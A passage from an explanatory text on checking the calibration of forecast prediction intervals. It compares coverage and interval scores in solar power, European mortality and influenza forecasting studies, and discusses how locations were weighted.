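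The wetland results range only from 31 to 35 hits out of 35, although they look very different across methods. Correct 90% intervals would cover at least 34 of 35 outcomes about 12% of the time, so the uncorrected forest's 97% coverage is weak evidence that its wetland intervals were too wide. The single correction's 100% coverage is stronger evidence, since correct intervals would achieve it only 2.5% of the time. Hints and colleagues also advise caution about the wetland corrections because there were so few observations.

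### Near misses and distant misses in solar forecasts

In the 2025 solar study by Moradi and colleagues, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in the United States issued both the site and system forecasts a day ahead. The table gives results for the original 90% intervals, with all quantities except coverage as percentages of capacity. The last column shows how far misses fall outside the interval on average. It is calculated by subtracting the width from the interval score, which gives the average penalty, and then dividing by 20 and by the miss rate.

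| Forecast | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score | Average distance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midcontinent, total | 82.1% | 12.6 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| Southwest Power Pool, total | 80.9% | 13.9 | 18.5 | 1.2 |
| Texas, total | 77.5% | 19.3 | 34.6 | 3.4 |
| Midcontinent, sites | 71.2% | 20.4 | 34.0 | 2.4 |
| Southwest Power Pool, sites | 58.8% | 21.0 | 81.4 | 7.3 |
| Texas, sites | 47.9% | 20.7 | 133.0 | 10.8 |

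At the site level, the mean interval widths in the three systems were almost identical, but coverage ranged from 48% to 71%. For the system totals, coverage in Texas was less than 5 percentage points lower than in the Midcontinent system, but misses in Texas were about ten times as far outside the interval (3.4% of capacity, compared with 0.3%). A grid operator could probably ignore misses of the smaller size, but not the larger.

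A standard conformal correction, which adds the same margin at every hour, raised coverage of the Midcontinent total from 82.1% to 93.3% but left the interval score unchanged at 13.9. It increased the mean width by only 0.4% of capacity, so most of the misses it removed must have been very close to the original bounds.

Giving more weight to past errors from similar hours improved the forecasts much more. One version had 91.9% coverage, a mean width of 9.0 and an interval score of 10.4. Moradi and colleagues examined the adjustments by hour in the Southwest Power Pool, where this approach widened the intervals in the early morning and evening and often narrowed them around midday.

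At the Texas sites, the standard correction improved both measures, raising average coverage from 47.9% to 90.1% and reducing the interval score from 133 to 71. The corrected intervals spanned 48% of a site's capacity on average, so they represented the uncertainty realistically but did not give users a precise forecast.

### From site forecasts to a system total

An operator who has only site forecasts needs to combine them to forecast total output. Moradi and colleagues (2026) first did this as if errors at different sites were independent. The resulting 90% intervals covered 12.7% of outcomes in the Midcontinent system, 14.5% in Texas and 25.7% in the Southwest Power Pool.

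Even weak correlation between sites can cause a failure this large. Suppose the errors at the Midcontinent system's 751 sites are normal with equal standard deviations, and the correlation between any two sites is 0.1. The standard deviation of the total error is then √(1 + 750 × 0.1) ≈ 8.7 times what it would be if the errors were independent. This factor is the square root of the design effect described earlier. Intervals for the total that ignore the correlation are too narrow by the same factor, so nominal 90% intervals cover only 15% of outcomes, even if the intervals at every site have correct coverage.

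Moradi and colleagues then used a Gaussian copula, a model of how the site errors vary together:

1. Convert each past outcome to its PIT value, and convert that to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
2. Estimate the correlations of these normal values between sites.
3. Draw 1,000 sets of normal values with the same correlations.
4. Convert each value back to an output using the site's forecast distribution, and add up the outputs in each set.
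5. Take the 5% and 95% quantiles of the 1,000 totals.

This raised coverage to between 60% and 66%, which was still too low, partly because the site forecasts had too little coverage. The researchers therefore recalibrated the totals, once with the same correction for all hours and once with more weight on similar hours.

| Power system | Correction | Coverage | Mean width (% of capacity) | Interval score |
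|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midcontinent | Same for all hours | 88.5% | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| Midcontinent | Weighted by similarity | 94.0% | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| Southwest Power Pool | Same for all hours | 88.4% | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| Southwest Power Pool | Weighted by similarity | 93.7% | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Texas | Same for all hours | 90.4% | 25.1 | 30.1 |
| Texas | Weighted by similarity | 92.8% | 26.2 | 29.2 |

In all three systems, the correction with the better interval score had coverage further from the nominal 90%. In the Midcontinent system and the Southwest Power Pool, the correction with coverage closer to 90% produced intervals that were wider and also missed more often. In Texas the choice is less clear, because the correction with the better score had wider intervals and its score was only 3% lower.

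### Seasonal errors in mortality forecasts

*Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* (Duerst and Schöley, 2024) forecasts weekly deaths in 23 European countries up to two years ahead. Such forecasts provide the baseline for estimating excess deaths, the number above what would be expected without an event such as a pandemic. The paper uses three kinds of 95% interval around the same central forecasts.

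The standard intervals came from a negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts, and had nearly the same relative width all year. The second kind came from a skewed distribution fitted to past forecast errors, with a spread that varied by season. The third kind used the raw quantiles of past errors. Duerst and Schöley fitted the error distributions to five earlier test periods in each country and checked coverage on two later ones.

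| 95% intervals | All year | Dec–Feb | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov | Interval score, all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% | 0.365 |
| Skewed error distribution | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% | 0.346 |
| Raw quantiles of errors | 86% | 86% | 82% | 86% | 91% | 0.398 |

The standard intervals had the best overall coverage, because excess coverage in autumn offset much of the shortfall in winter. The intervals from the skewed error distribution had interval scores 5% better over the year and 16% better in winter. In summer, the standard intervals had both better coverage and a better interval score.

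Duerst and Schöley conclude that the skewed distribution gave better calibrated intervals overall. Its coverage was more even, but still below 95% in every season and 6 percentage points too low in winter and spring. The better score therefore shows only that these intervals were preferable to the standard ones.

The seasonal error affects how unusual a rise in deaths appears. With the standard intervals, excess deaths of 8% to 12% would fall outside the 95% interval in most countries at any time of year. The seasonal intervals raise this threshold to as much as 16%, and higher in small populations such as Luxembourg's. In France, the estimated chance of at least 10% excess deaths in a normal week peaks at about 20% in winter and is close to zero in spring.

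### Epidemic forecasts

Coverage and scores also gave different rankings in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, which concerns influenza hospital admissions in the United States. An ensemble combines forecasts from several models, and the trained ensembles weighted those models using data from the preceding weeks. In the 2023–24 season, every trained ensemble for states and territories had coverage closer to 95% than the untrained ensemble, but one of them, a median with a four-week training window, did not have a better weighted interval score.

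The season covered only 23 weeks of forecasts. For the national ensembles, one extra miss at a given horizon would lower coverage by about 4 percentage points, so small differences in coverage are weak evidence. The state ensembles had more observations, but an epidemic can cause misses in many states in the same week, and the combined figure does not show any differences between states.

In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, the 90% intervals for influenza admissions usually covered more than 90% of outcomes, but coverage dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected. A seasonal average could therefore suggest that the intervals were too wide, even though they covered too few outcomes as the epidemic began to grow.

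### How the studies weighted their locations

In the soil, solar and mortality studies, each location had the same or nearly the same number of test observations.

| Study | Weighting in the coverage figure | Observations per location | Uncertainty reported for PICP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidinger and Heuvelink | Each test site equally | One | Range over 25 splits |
| Hints and colleagues | Each sampling point equally | One | None |
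| Moradi and colleagues, 2025, sites | Each site equally within its power system | Nearly equal numbers of daylight hours | None |
| Moradi and colleagues, 2026, totals | Each test week equally | One series per power system | None |
| Duerst and Schöley | Each weekly forecast equally | Two periods of 104 weeks per country | None |

Pooled and site-averaged coverage would therefore be almost the same in these studies. Weighting by week has a small effect in the 2026 solar study. Its test period ran from July to December and excluded the night, so a December week contained fewer hours than a July week and each December hour counted for more.

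Neither soil study can estimate coverage at an individual site, because each has only one observation per site. Schmidinger and Heuvelink's error bars contain the middle 80% of results from their 25 splits, which shows how much coverage depended on the split. But the splits all reuse the same 2,016 samples. Even if those samples were independent, the average coverage of 90% intervals would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and more splits would not reduce it.

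Random splits and cross-validation also place test sites among training sites, so they give little information about regions without samples. Hints and colleagues found that interval width in Estonia was only weakly related to how much the environment at each place differed from the training data. With one method, intervals tended to be narrower where the environment differed more. A narrow interval on their map therefore does not show that the training data included similar soil. Their observations came from several existing collections as well as new sampling, so the overall coverage applies to the sampled sites and may not hold across Estonia's land area.

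The solar averages do not show how coverage varied among the 1,149 sites. Each site had thousands of test hours, but all were from a single year, and neighbouring sites shared weather. The two papers also give different years for the Texas data, 2019 in the first and 2018 in the second.

The mortality study's test periods contain about 4,800 weekly forecasts. If these were independent, the standard error of total coverage would be only about 0.3 percentage points. But the winter figure comes from at most four winters, and a severe influenza season can raise deaths in many countries at once. Coverage for all 23 countries together also does not reveal whether the winter shortfall was similar everywhere or much worse in a few.
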